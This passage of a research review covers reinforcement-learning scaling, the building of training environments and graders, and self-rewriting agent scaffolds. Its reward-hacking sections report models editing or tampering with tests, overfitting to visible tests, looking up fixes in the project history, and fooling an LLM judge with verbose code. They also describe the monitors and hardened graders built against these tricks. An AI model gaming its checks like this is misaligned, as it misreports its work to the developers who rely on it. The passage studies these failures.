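A straight-line trend also gives little indication of where it will end. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to two training runs on the same 14-billion-parameter model. The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable over the fitted range. They then extended both runs to almost twice the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code began to level off.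 Predictions worked well for mathematics and less well for coding and planning, which are more like an AI researcher's work.

### How reinforcement learning depends on the base model

Studying pretraining and reinforcement learning together would cost too much with large language models, so Shen and colleagues used chess models. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then trained some of them with reinforcement learning on puzzles with a known solution. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute. Models that predicted human moves better after pretraining reached higher scores for the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more games also improved faster. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematical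 text, showed the same pattern.

Better pretraining therefore raises the starting point and makes each further unit of reinforcement learning more productive. Khatri and colleagues similarly found that a larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

Shen and colleagues also used their fitted law to estimate the best share of a fixed budget to spend on reinforcement learning. It rose with the budget, from about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters to 28% for one of 680 million. Ord's exchange rate gives a similar answer. If a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning is worth a 100-fold increase in pretraining, then a 1% increase in reinforcement learning is worth an increase of about a third of a percent in pretraining. The best split is then to spend a third as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, or a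 quarter of the total. The agreement may be a coincidence, since one estimate comes from chess puzzles and the other from OpenAI's charts. Both suggest that a developer that spends equally on the two, like xAI with Grok 4, would gain more from a bigger base model than from more reinforcement learning.

### How Ord's forecast has fared

In the October 2025 version of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord expected a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute to bring one more jump in reasoning ability, after which scaling would no longer be cheap. His November version allowed for "another jump or two" from a further 10- or 100-fold increase. Epoch AI had reached a similar view in September with a different argument. It cited an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, and concluded that such growth could not last much more than a year.

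The richest developers could afford to scale up reinforcement learning roughly tenfold from Grok 4's level, but not a hundredfold, at least at 2025 prices. Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. If half of that was reinforcement learning, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would bring the total to about $2.75 billion, and a hundredfold increase would bring it to about $25 billion. For comparison, Epoch AI cited a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on all its research compute in 2025. If reinforcement learning had kept growing tenfold every four months from Grok 4's scale, it would have cost about $250 billion by July 2026.

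Developers have continued past the range where, by Ord's account, scaling up reinforcement learning adds little to total compute. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further on the same pretrained model, until post-training had used more compute than pretraining. If the two ended up close to equal, reinforcement learning had started at about 5% of pretraining, and the twentyfold increase only about doubled the total. Cursor was therefore reaching the end of that range. For its next model, it is working with SpaceXAI to train a much larger one from scratch, with ten times as much total compute.

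OpenAI also went back to pretraining, with GPT-5.5. Both decisions would be expected if developers could no longer scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute, but they are weak evidence for it. A better base model makes reinforcement learning work better, so a developer might want a bigger base even if reinforcement learning could still produce large gains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their training for outsiders to know what share of compute each now uses for reinforcement learning.

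Ord's broader conclusion has held up less well. He wrote that, with pretraining stalled and reinforcement learning near its limit, the field might be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, except through longer thinking. Pretraining did not stay stalled, and GPT-5.5's gains over GPT-5.4 did not come from longer thinking. Meta says its new pretraining recipe can match the capability of its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Because that gain comes from pretraining, it does not help a developer who wants to keep an old base model.

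### What this means for headroom

Once a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, adding compute alone probably leaves little room for improvement on the same base model. If Ord's slope is right, two further tenfold increases in reinforcement learning would add about 30 points on a test in the middle of its range, or let the model do the same work with a tenth of the tokens, but would multiply total training compute by about 50. If better algorithms have since doubled the slope, as ScaleRL did relative to GRPO in much smaller experiments, the same compute would add 60 points and saturate most tests.

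Better methods are a more promising source of further gains, because the ceiling depends partly on the training recipe. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling on an unchanged base model by fixing numerical precision. But their larger model still did better with much less compute, even though its recipe was unchanged.

It is also unclear whether more reinforcement learning widens the range of problems that a base model can solve. Meta's result over 16 attempts suggests that it can. In the chess experiments, however, scores over 16 attempts barely moved for the larger models, and additional pretraining often raised them more. Cheng and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts and found that on most mathematics tests, the trained model solved fewer problems at least once than its base did. On a planning puzzle that the base rarely solved, though, training raised the share solved at least once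 from 34% to 51%. They also found that 12.7% of the trained model's written solutions used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of those strategies might have turned up in a larger sample, so this does not prove that the model learned them from scratch.

For a software feedback loop, time matters as much as money. With a fixed stock of chips, a reinforcement learning run that uses ten times the compute takes ten times as long. If a run that matches pretraining compute takes three months on all of a developer's chips, a run ten times larger takes two and a half years, far longer than a new pretraining run. To keep going, the loop would therefore need better algorithms and environments that let a model gain more from the same compute.

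## Training environments and graders

Reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of new tasks as well as chips. Developers could cheaply collect the mathematics and programming problems used to train the first reasoning models. Agents that repair software or fill in spreadsheets also need environments with tools they can use, and building these environments has become an industry.

### A software repair task

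Many coding environments start from a bug that a programmer once fixed. The programmer submitted the fix as a pull request, a proposed change to the repository that stores a project's code and history. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers turn such a change into a task consisting of a problem description, a working copy of the software and a set of tests. The programmer's fix, called the gold patch, shows that the task can be solved.

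Suppose a library for reading durations turns "1h30m" into 60 minutes. The model gets a description of the bug and a container, a sealed-off system with the project installed as it was just before the fix. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes environments of this type, in which the model can edit files, run shell commands and run tests. The model might find the function, reproduce the error, change a few lines and rerun the tests, reading the output of each step before choosing the next.

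When the model finishes, the grader runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the gold patch and should now pass, such as a test that "1h30m" gives 90 minutes. The second group passed before and must still pass, so the model isn't rewarded for fixing one thing by breaking another. The model usually earns the reward only if every test passes. Developers can check the task itself in much the same way. In *SWE-Next*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the tests before and after each real code change and kept only changes that improved the results without breaking anything.

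The developer also has to hide the answer, because a model can look up the fix in the project's history. The KAT-Coder team removed that history. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a model that looked at later changes to the code while working on SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark.

### Where environments come from

Public code repositories are the largest source of tasks, but few pull requests are usable. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) started with 29.5 million pull requests and ended with 32,079 tasks, or about one in 900. Most pull requests lacked tests or a link to a written report of the problem. An AI agent then tried to install each project and succeeded on the first attempt for only about 20% of repositories.

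Other teams have produced both smaller and much larger collections. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) gives the figures for the two earlier ones in the table.

| Collection | How the team made the tasks | Number of tasks | Storage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym (2025) | People configured the software for each task | About 2,400 | About 6 TB | *SWE-MiniSandbox* |
| SWE-Mirror (2025) | Many tasks share one installed environment | 60,000 | About 100 GB | *SWE-MiniSandbox* |
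| SWE-rebench V2 (2026) | An agent installed each project | 32,079 | 26 TiB | *SWE-rebench V2* |
| SWE-Universe (2026) | Automated building from 33.3 million pull requests | 807,693 | – | *SWE-Universe* (2026) |

Office work leaves no comparable public record, so vendors hire people to recreate it. They build copies of Slack, Salesforce or a spreadsheet program, and one copy can support hundreds of tasks. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces* describes Cirrus Sleep, an invented pillow manufacturer that the data company Turing created accounts, internal emails and office gossip for. Former lawyers, bankers and consultants write the harder cases, including a fictional wrongful-death lawsuit with more than 100 documents.

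According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, vendors also spend heavily on companies' private code, which contains bugs along with the engineers' fixes. Other tasks come from textbook questions or from AI research, such as getting a small language model to train as fast as possible. RSI-Dojo is a set of environments for teaching models to do post-training.

### Prices and spending

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare. A website copy costs about $20,000, and a close copy of a complex product like Slack perhaps $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. For SWE-rebench V2, all the model use needed to install the projects cost about $1,900, or six cents per finished task. That figure leaves out storage and the machines that ran the tests, but the price gap is still very large.

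Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should pay the higher prices, because a poor task that saves a few hundred dollars could waste far more in chip time. They assume that the model makes 64 attempts each time a task is used, and that each attempt takes 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, the price of Grok 4's output. Each use therefore costs $480 in compute, and five uses over the task's lifetime cost $2,400.

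All three work at Mechanize, which sells environments, and the calculation uses the selling price of compute rather than its cost. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that serving customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. At that ratio, compute that sells for $2,400 would cost the developer about $360. The selling price is the right one to use only if the chips would otherwise serve paying customers, which may be true of Anthropic, since it says that demand exceeds its capacity. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast. At the 100,000 that Erdil and colleagues reported for frontier tasks in August 2025, the lifetime compute comes to $480 at the selling price.

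Total spending is harder to establish. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the next year. Wing VC, an investor, estimated in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year with coding and computer-use vendors, and expected laboratories' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the first was a budget under discussion and the second covers only some vendors. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend $1 billion in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030, but these figures include payments to human experts.

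Vendor sales suggest that the market has kept growing. Halluminate, a nine-person firm that simulates financial work, told Inc. Russia that its annualised revenue had passed $50 million. ChinaTalk estimates that American companies sell about $500 million of data to Chinese laboratories, including some environments. In October 2026, the data company micro1 committed $1 billion over 12 months to buying company data for training agents, according to *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026).

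Laboratories still spend much more on compute than on environments. Anthropic used at least $5.9 billion of compute on training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026, so $1 billion a year on environments would be about 8% of that annualized rate. Barber and Denain's interviewees described quality control as the bottleneck. They could find experts, but struggled to manage them and to make sure the experts weren't passing off a language model's work as their own.

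### Difficulty and wear

Because a model learns only from tasks that it sometimes solves, several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%. At a 2% pass rate, the chance of at least one success is only 28% in a group of 16 attempts, the size that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and 73% in a group of 64. If no attempt succeeds, the task may be impossible, so a vendor may pay an expert to try to solve it without seeing the answer.

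Developers also want tasks of varying difficulty that can work as a curriculum. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Another wanted the tasks to share skills, so that practice on one helps with the next.

ChinaTalk finds that training environments lose value as models improve, which encourages vendors to sell each one to many customers quickly. Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, has a commercial interest in demand for harder environments. He estimates that their difficulty must roughly double every six to eight months to keep improving frontier models, which would be a three- to fourfold increase each year. Environments are therefore a recurring cost for a developer trying to get more out of one base model.

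### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a reward without doing the intended work. In a bug-fixing task, it might edit the tests, find the original fix online or write code that handles only the visible test cases. The training algorithm uses only the reward, so it reinforces these attempts as strongly as legitimate ones.

Harder tasks make the problem worse. Suppose a model finds a loophole in 1% of its attempts. If it legitimately solves the task in 50% of attempts, about one reward in 50 is false. If it does so in only 2%, a third of the rewards are false, and training may reinforce use of the loophole before the model learns the skill. A grader that was adequate for easy tasks can therefore fail on the harder tasks needed to train a more capable model.

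*The Verification Horizon* (2026) measured such behaviour when the model Qwen-Turbo attempted software tasks. An automated review found that 30% of attempts overfitted to the visible tests and 3.7% tampered with the tests' expected results. In this environment, which the researchers had already hardened, attempts that overfitted passed the grader 51.6% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. By these figures, about a quarter of all rewarded attempts still showed overfitting. Some of those solutions may have been correct anyway, since the review flagged behaviour rather than wrong code. In response, the researchers added a monitor that checks the whole attempt during training, in addition to the final result.

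Graders that rely on a language model have other weaknesses. In training experiments described in *Gaia2* (2026), an agent had to search for information and report it in a single message. It learned to fill the message with increasingly complicated code, which led the judge model to accept wrong answers. Adding a check on the message's style stopped this.

Most defences close known loopholes. The graders in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a set of long coding tasks, stop the agent's processes before computing the reward and give zero if the agent prevents tests from running. Some official tests are public, and an agent could memorise the expected outputs, so the graders also run altered versions, such as Ethereum tests with different account balances. The developers attacked their own graders to find further weaknesses. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) instead plants detectable loopholes in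 environments so that researchers can measure how often a model uses them.

Barber and Denain note that models have become better at avoiding reward hacking, but their interviewees still ranked resistance to it as the most important quality of an environment.

### Tests that accept wrong code

Weak tests can reward wrong code even when a model isn't trying to cheat. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a model tried to write patches that would pass a task's tests without solving the problem. It appeared to succeed on 14 tasks, 28.6% of the sample, but a check against the gold patch ruled out three, leaving about 22%.

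The researchers then tried to repair the tests automatically. A new test works if the gold patch passes it and the false solution fails it. They asked a judge model whether each new test worked, then ran the tests to check its answers. Of the 61 tests it approved that could be checked by running them, 30 did not work. It declared seven vulnerable tasks repaired, but only one was. The sample is small, but the result is a strong reason to run every test rather than ask a model.

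Tests can also reject correct code. If a description never mentions the function name that a test expects, honest solutions may all fail and the model learns nothing. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes checking whether tests match the stated requirements and allow other correct solutions, and using a separate judge to find tests that are too weak. If that judge is no better than the one in the audit, it will miss many weak tests.

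### Tasks that models write

Models already do much of the work of building coding environments. In the simplest design, used by SWE-smith, a model inserts a bug into working code, which a model then has to fix in a separate attempt. The project's existing tests can grade the fix, so grading doesn't rely on a model's own idea of correct behaviour.

*Change2Task* (2026) describes how to recreate real bugs in a project's current code, so that many tasks can share one installation. Directly reversing an old fix produced a usable task in 13 of 100 cases, and the full procedure did so in 81. The team also made 1,000 tasks from 11 private repositories, so a company could produce environments from its own code. These figures measure only whether tasks are valid, and a model may still learn very little from a valid task.

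Developers are extending the approach to work that tests can't check completely. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a slide-writing environment whose grader renders each slide and checks the layout. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) uses synthetic tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations, with a separate grading scheme for each task. Reinforcement learning on an existing open model, GLM-5.3 Flash, raised its scores on six tests of professional work by 4.1 points on average, and its answers became 6.5% shorter. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that training on synthetic tasks can improve a model's performance on work with no single right answer.

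If models could write and check tasks reliably, the supply of environments would grow with the number of AI workers rather than the number of human experts. ChinaTalk expects developers to have strong models build slide-making environments instead of buying them. Any software feedback loop sustained by better environments alone would then depend largely on checking, which was the weak point in the audit.

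### How far the gains transfer

The public evidence that training in one domain helps in another is thin. In 2025, SemiAnalysis gave the example of OpenAI's o3, which could work out where a photograph was taken by zooming in and reasoning about details, although OpenAI had apparently not trained it for that task. However, Ho and Berg found almost no gain from reasoning on GeoBench, which tests the same skill. Both observations could be right if o3's advantage came from its image tools. The Ultramarine gains are weaker evidence of broad transfer, since the company trained and tested the model on similar work.

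R1-Zero is clear evidence against broad transfer, because training on mathematics, programming and science left it almost level with V3 at fixing real software. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others, and an interviewee thought that demand for them might be shrinking. Laboratories also keep buying environments for one profession after another, which they would have less reason to do if skills transferred easily. However, even modest gains might justify these purchases, since environments cost so much less than compute.

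The audit of coding environments cites evidence that models which learn to hack rewards in coding go on to misbehave more broadly. A flawed grader could therefore cause misbehavior outside the task it grades.

### Work without a cheap grader

Programs cannot check the quality of much valuable work, such as legal memos, business advice, the design of a large program and the choice of a research question. Even in software, solutions that pass the same tests can differ in how easy they are to maintain. A developer can pay experts to write a scoring guide and have a model apply it, but the scores then depend on the guide and on a grader that the model being trained may learn to fool.

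Some AI research tasks are easy to grade, but the most important decisions are not. A program can time how long a small model takes to train, but grading each attempt requires a training run. If each run took 8 GPU-hours, 64 attempts at one task would take 512 GPU-hours. The 147,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek used for R1 would cover one pass through only 287 such tasks, not counting the compute for the model making the attempts. Choices about which experiments to run are even harder to grade, because the right choice may depend on results from many other projects.

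## Scaffolds, including scaffolds that rewrite themselves

Changing a scaffold, unlike reinforcement learning, leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it can change a score about as much as switching models. A scaffold is mostly code and written instructions, so an agent that can edit software can edit its own scaffold. Since 2023, several research groups have built systems that repeatedly edit their own scaffolds.

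### What a scaffold does

A scaffold, often called a harness, runs the model in a loop. At each step, it sends the model one input containing the instructions, the task and the record of earlier steps. It then runs any command in the reply and adds its output to the record. The loop repeats until a reply marks the task as finished or the budget runs out.

Much of a scaffold's work is choosing what goes into that input, since a model can read only so much text at once. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a limit of 200,000 tokens and up to 300 turns. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the record reaches the limit after 100 turns and the scaffold has to shorten it. If the scaffold cuts the message that explained an earlier error, the model may make the same error again. Some scaffolds reduce this risk by letting the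 model keep notes in a file, which it can read in later steps or attempts. Others hand part of the job to a second copy of the model, which starts with an empty record and returns only its findings.

The scaffold also determines which tools the model can use and what it must check before stopping. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the small open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had to write a script to extract data. In a simple scaffold, the model wrote the script, ran into errors while editing it, deleted the file and stopped. In a revised scaffold, any tool error triggered a reminder to create missing files immediately. The model rewrote the script, fixed it, tested the output and passed. It could write the script in both cases, but the simple scaffold let it finish without one.

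### The same model in different scaffolds

The ARC Prize Foundation publishes ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that an agent has to work out without instructions. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it uses compared with people. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The first score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and the second is closer to what a customer could get from it with a suitable scaffold.

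Wang and colleagues ran two other models on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, with a limit of 2,000 actions in every scaffold. VISTA is a scaffold built for these games.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own coding agent (Claude Code or Codex) | 44.3 | 4.6 |
| VISTA, without updates to its memory | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| VISTA, with memory that the agent updates as it plays | 59.3 | 25.9 |
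| VISTA, with memory, skills and tools that the agent updates | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Moving from the vendor's scaffold to plain VISTA more than quadrupled Terra's score but did not improve Opus's. Both models scored much higher when they could write their own tools, such as one that lists the differences between two frames of a game. Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100 in one game, but Opus's fell from 18.5 to 3.6 in another.

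Scores on public games can also overstate how well a scaffold works, because its developers can study the games. VISTA's developers reported perfect scores on all 25 public games with Claude Opus 5. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 30.16% for the same model on unpublished games. The scaffolds differed as well as the games, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from each.

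Johan Land's system for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, ran many approaches on top of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and combined their answers. It scored 72.9%, while the strongest version of GPT-5.2 scored about 54% by itself. Part of that gain came from making many more attempts at each puzzle, so the improvement reflects extra inference compute as well as a better scaffold.

Scaffolds also make a large difference on software tasks. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports that on Claw-SWE-Bench, with the prompt, budget and grader held fixed, scores varied by 27.4 points across scaffolds and 29.4 points across models. These ranges depend on the worst entry in each group, so a developer who already uses a good scaffold should expect to gain much less than 27 points.

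Weaker models seem to benefit most. *HarnessX* (2026) reports that automatically improved scaffolds raised scores on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, by 44.0% for the small model Qwen3.5-9B and by 11.2% for the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. This may be because a strong model already does what the scaffold would tell it to do. *Harness as a Language* (2026) shows that even in a minimal scaffold, prompting alone can produce memory and self-improvement, provided that the scaffold's basic loop is flexible enough.

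### Early systems that edit their own code

The first well-known system of this kind was the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, by Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues. It starts with a short program called an improver, which takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several rewrites and returns the best one. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to rewrite, scoring each version by how well it improved other programs. Using GPT-4, which stayed unchanged throughout, the improver rediscovered known search methods, such as keeping a population of candidates and combining the best ones.

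The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) applied the idea to a complete coding agent. Its name refers to a theoretical machine, proposed in 2003, that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. The newer system replaces the proof with a test. It works as follows:

1. Put one simple agent in an archive and score it on a set of coding tasks.
2. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
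3. Have the parent study past results and write a modified copy of its own code.
4. Test the copy on a few tasks, and on the rest only if it does well enough.
5. Add the copy and its score to the archive if it runs at all.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the best agent.

The archive keeps mediocre agents because a later improvement may build on one of them. The choice of parent in step 2 balances this against the wish to build on the best agent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, who extended the system, use a rule in which agent i, with score αᵢ and nᵢ working descendants, has the weight

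wᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−10(αᵢ − α_mid))) × 1/(1 + nᵢ),

where α_mid is the average score of the three best agents. Suppose the archive holds three agents that score 0.34, 0.30 and 0.14, and that only the best one has descendants, four of them. The average is 0.26 and the weights are 0.14, 0.60 and 0.23. The second-best agent therefore becomes the next parent 62% of the time and the best one only 14% of the time.

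The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on SWE-bench from 20% to 50%, and its score on Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Its developers estimate that one SWE-bench run costs about $22,000. Most of that pays for testing. A run has 80 rounds, each of which creates one new agent and tests it on up to 60 tasks, for a total of up to 4,800 attempts. At the $0.44 to $4.14 per coding task that Artificial Analysis measured, these attempts would cost about $2,100 to $19,900.

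Developers can reduce the cost of the search by choosing tasks that distinguish between candidates, since a task that all of them pass or all of them fail can't show which is better. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) describes a method that favours the tasks that best separate the candidates. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it cut the cost of the search by 67% to 80% and found scaffolds about as good.

### Hyperagents

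The Darwin Gödel Machine could not rewrite the step that analyses past results and decides what the agent should try to improve. People had written that step for coding. Hyperagents puts it in the same program as everything else, so the system can rewrite it too. The program has a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself. The starting version is minimal, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files.

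The table gives median results over five runs on held-out tests, except for the Polyglot score, which comes from the full benchmark, including a few tasks used in the search.

| Task | Starting agent | Best agent found | Comparison built by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, coding | 0.084 | 0.267 | – |
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0.0 | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| Writing reward functions to train a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.348 |

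The largest apparent gain, on paper review, overstates what the search added, because the starting agent scored zero only for failing to give its answers in the required format. Tossing a coin would score about 0.5 on these yes-or-no predictions. A better estimate is the improvement over the agent that people had built, from 0.63 to 0.71. The Polyglot gain is about the same as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, so making the improvement step editable did not clearly help with coding. It mattered more on paper review, where the original machine scored zero and reached 0.59 only after people had rewritten its improvement step for that task.

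### Self-Harness and HarnessDev

Self-Harness makes much smaller changes. The model that works inside the scaffold also proposes edits to it, but can change only certain parts, such as the instructions, the tools and the rules for recovering from errors. The system first runs the model on a set of tasks and groups the failures by what the grader rejected and which behaviour caused it. The model then proposes several distinct edits, each aimed at one kind of failure. The system tests every edit on those tasks and on a second set that the model never sees. It keeps only the edits that raise the number of solved tasks on at least one set and lower it on neither, then merges them.

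The edits it kept were mostly simple rules about how to work. After 50 tool messages, MiniMax M2.5 now gets an instruction to stop repeating itself, summarise the evidence and take the smallest remaining step. Qwen3.5 now has a rule against taking more than three exploratory steps in a row without changing the code or making a decision. The pass rates below come from the second set of tasks, before and after the edits.

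| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld, tasks across several apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

All nine scores rose, but the second set isn't a clean test because it was also used to choose which edits to keep. An edit with no effect has at least an even chance of scoring no worse on each set, so more than a quarter of useless edits would pass by luck. The sets are also small. GLM-5's gain on SWE-bench Verified is one extra success in 66 attempts, and MiniMax's gain on Terminal-Bench is nine extra in 42. GLM-5's gain on AppWorld, about 66 extra successes in 180 attempts, is far too large to be luck. The AppWorld edits fixed problems that instructions can fix, by making the agent retrieve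 all the relevant information from the apps before acting and signal correctly that it had finished.

Self-Harness starts from a working scaffold, whereas HarnessDev (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether a model can build one. According to Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, the model first creates a runnable system from a minimal seed, then keeps improving it using feedback from the tasks. Separating the two stages is useful because a model that has seen many standard scaffolds in training could be good at assembling one without being able to diagnose its faults.

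### Rewriting the scaffold or trying again

A system that rewrites its scaffold attempts the same tasks many times in the process. Wang and colleagues therefore compared such a system with an agent that makes the same number of attempts in an unchanged scaffold. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five attempts per task. When tests were available, the system could see which attempts had succeeded, so the last column counts a task as solved if any of the five passed. Scores are averages over the three models.

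| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt in the original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts in sequence, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Rewriting one scaffold for all the tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Rewriting the scaffold separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Rewriting the scaffold never beat the best of the simpler methods. Without tests, rewriting a shared scaffold did slightly worse than leaving it alone, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. With tests, the rewritten scaffold raised the success rate of a single attempt by only about two points, so most of the apparent gain came from having five tries.

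Wang and colleagues also ran a cleaner test than the one in Self-Harness. They rewrote the scaffold using 45 tasks, chose the best version on 10 others and measured it on a further 34. The average score on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after rewriting. This is the strongest evidence against treating gains on the tasks used for rewriting as general improvements, although it covers one rewriting method and one benchmark. Wang and colleagues switched off an agent in the original method that looked up existing scaffolds for the benchmark.

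They suggest that strong models already do well on Terminal-Bench with little more than a command line, so the remaining failures probably come from the model. This fits the results on games, where a good scaffold matters more. In the ARC-AGI-3 table above, letting the agent rewrite everything beat replaying in a fixed scaffold by about 80% for both models. On five longer games, with 12 hours of play each, the advantage was 13.3% for Opus 4.8 and 8.5% for GPT-5.4. But the agent adapted its scaffold to one game at a time in those experiments, so the gains don't show that it found a scaffold that would work elsewhere. Games also give detailed feedback at almost every step, which AI research rarely does.

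### Whether better agents make better improvers

For a software feedback loop, it matters whether an agent that gets better at tasks also gets better at improving scaffolds. The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes it does, which is reasonable for coding, since editing its own scaffold is a coding task. Hyperagents tested the assumption outside coding. Agents that had evolved on paper review and designing robot rewards were moved to grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The meta agent was then kept fixed, and the test measured how much it could improve the task agent in 50 rounds.

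| What they carried over from the earlier tasks | Median gain on mathematics grading |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| The task agent only | 0.100 |
| The meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. Agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing when moved to another task, even in the version that people had adapted to paper review and robot rewards. Practice at improving agents therefore carried over to new tasks, but being good at one task did not make an agent good at improving agents for another. The evolved meta agents had added a record of scores across rounds and a memory of what had worked, which would help on almost any task.

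The size of the gain is hard to interpret. The starting agent again scored zero because of its answer format, so much of the 0.62 may come from a meta agent fixing the format. The result with only the task agent also varied widely, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.56. The best grader from the transfer test scored 0.63, below the 0.67 of a grader built by people.

The gains also flattened quickly. When the team let the transferred agents keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds instead of 50, the median score reached only 0.640. A run that started from scratch reached 0.610, also after 200 rounds, and the difference was not statistically significant. Practice at improving agents therefore helped the system improve faster at first and perhaps finish slightly higher. The team says it has not shown self-accelerating improvement, because the model, the tasks, the scoring and the method of choosing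 parents stayed fixed.

Other researchers are trying to measure the skill of improving a scaffold directly. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) separates the ability to update a scaffold from the ability to benefit from one. *Towards Direct Evaluation of Harness Optimizers via Priority Ranking* (2026) points out that researchers usually judge an improver by the final score alone, although many of its intermediate edits make the agent worse. A search that tests every edit and discards the bad ones can still succeed, but it uses test runs on the bad ones.

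There is less evidence about moving a scaffold between models. The agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced still outperformed the starting agent when run on other models. However, Self-Harness kept different edits for different models. *Harness-Bench* (2026) also cites a finding that proprietary models do best in their own vendor's agents, which suggests that some of the gain comes from how well the model and agent fit each other.

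### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training

All the systems above leave the model unchanged. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind described in 2025, is a scaffold whose output can make the next model cheaper to train. A person supplies a program and an automatic way to score it. AlphaEvolve shows earlier versions and their scores to Google's Gemini models, asks for changes, runs the new versions and keeps the promising ones in a database. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, it does not change its own code.

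One of those programs was a routine that splits large matrix multiplications into pieces for Google's chips. AlphaEvolve found a split that made the routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used routine for running language models on GPUs, by up to 32.5%. In Google's data centres, it found a scheduling rule that recovered about 0.7% of computing capacity.

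Gains of this kind run out because each routine takes up a limited share of training time. AlphaEvolve made one routine 23% faster, which cut that routine's running time by about 19% but total training time by only 1%. The routine therefore took up only about 5% of training time, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve would need to find about 70 separate improvements of 1% each to double the training that the same chips could do. Each saving counts in a software feedback loop because the chips stay the same, but a developer benefits only when it trains again. Google DeepMind described the gains as moderate and the time from one version of AlphaEvolve to the next as a matter of months.

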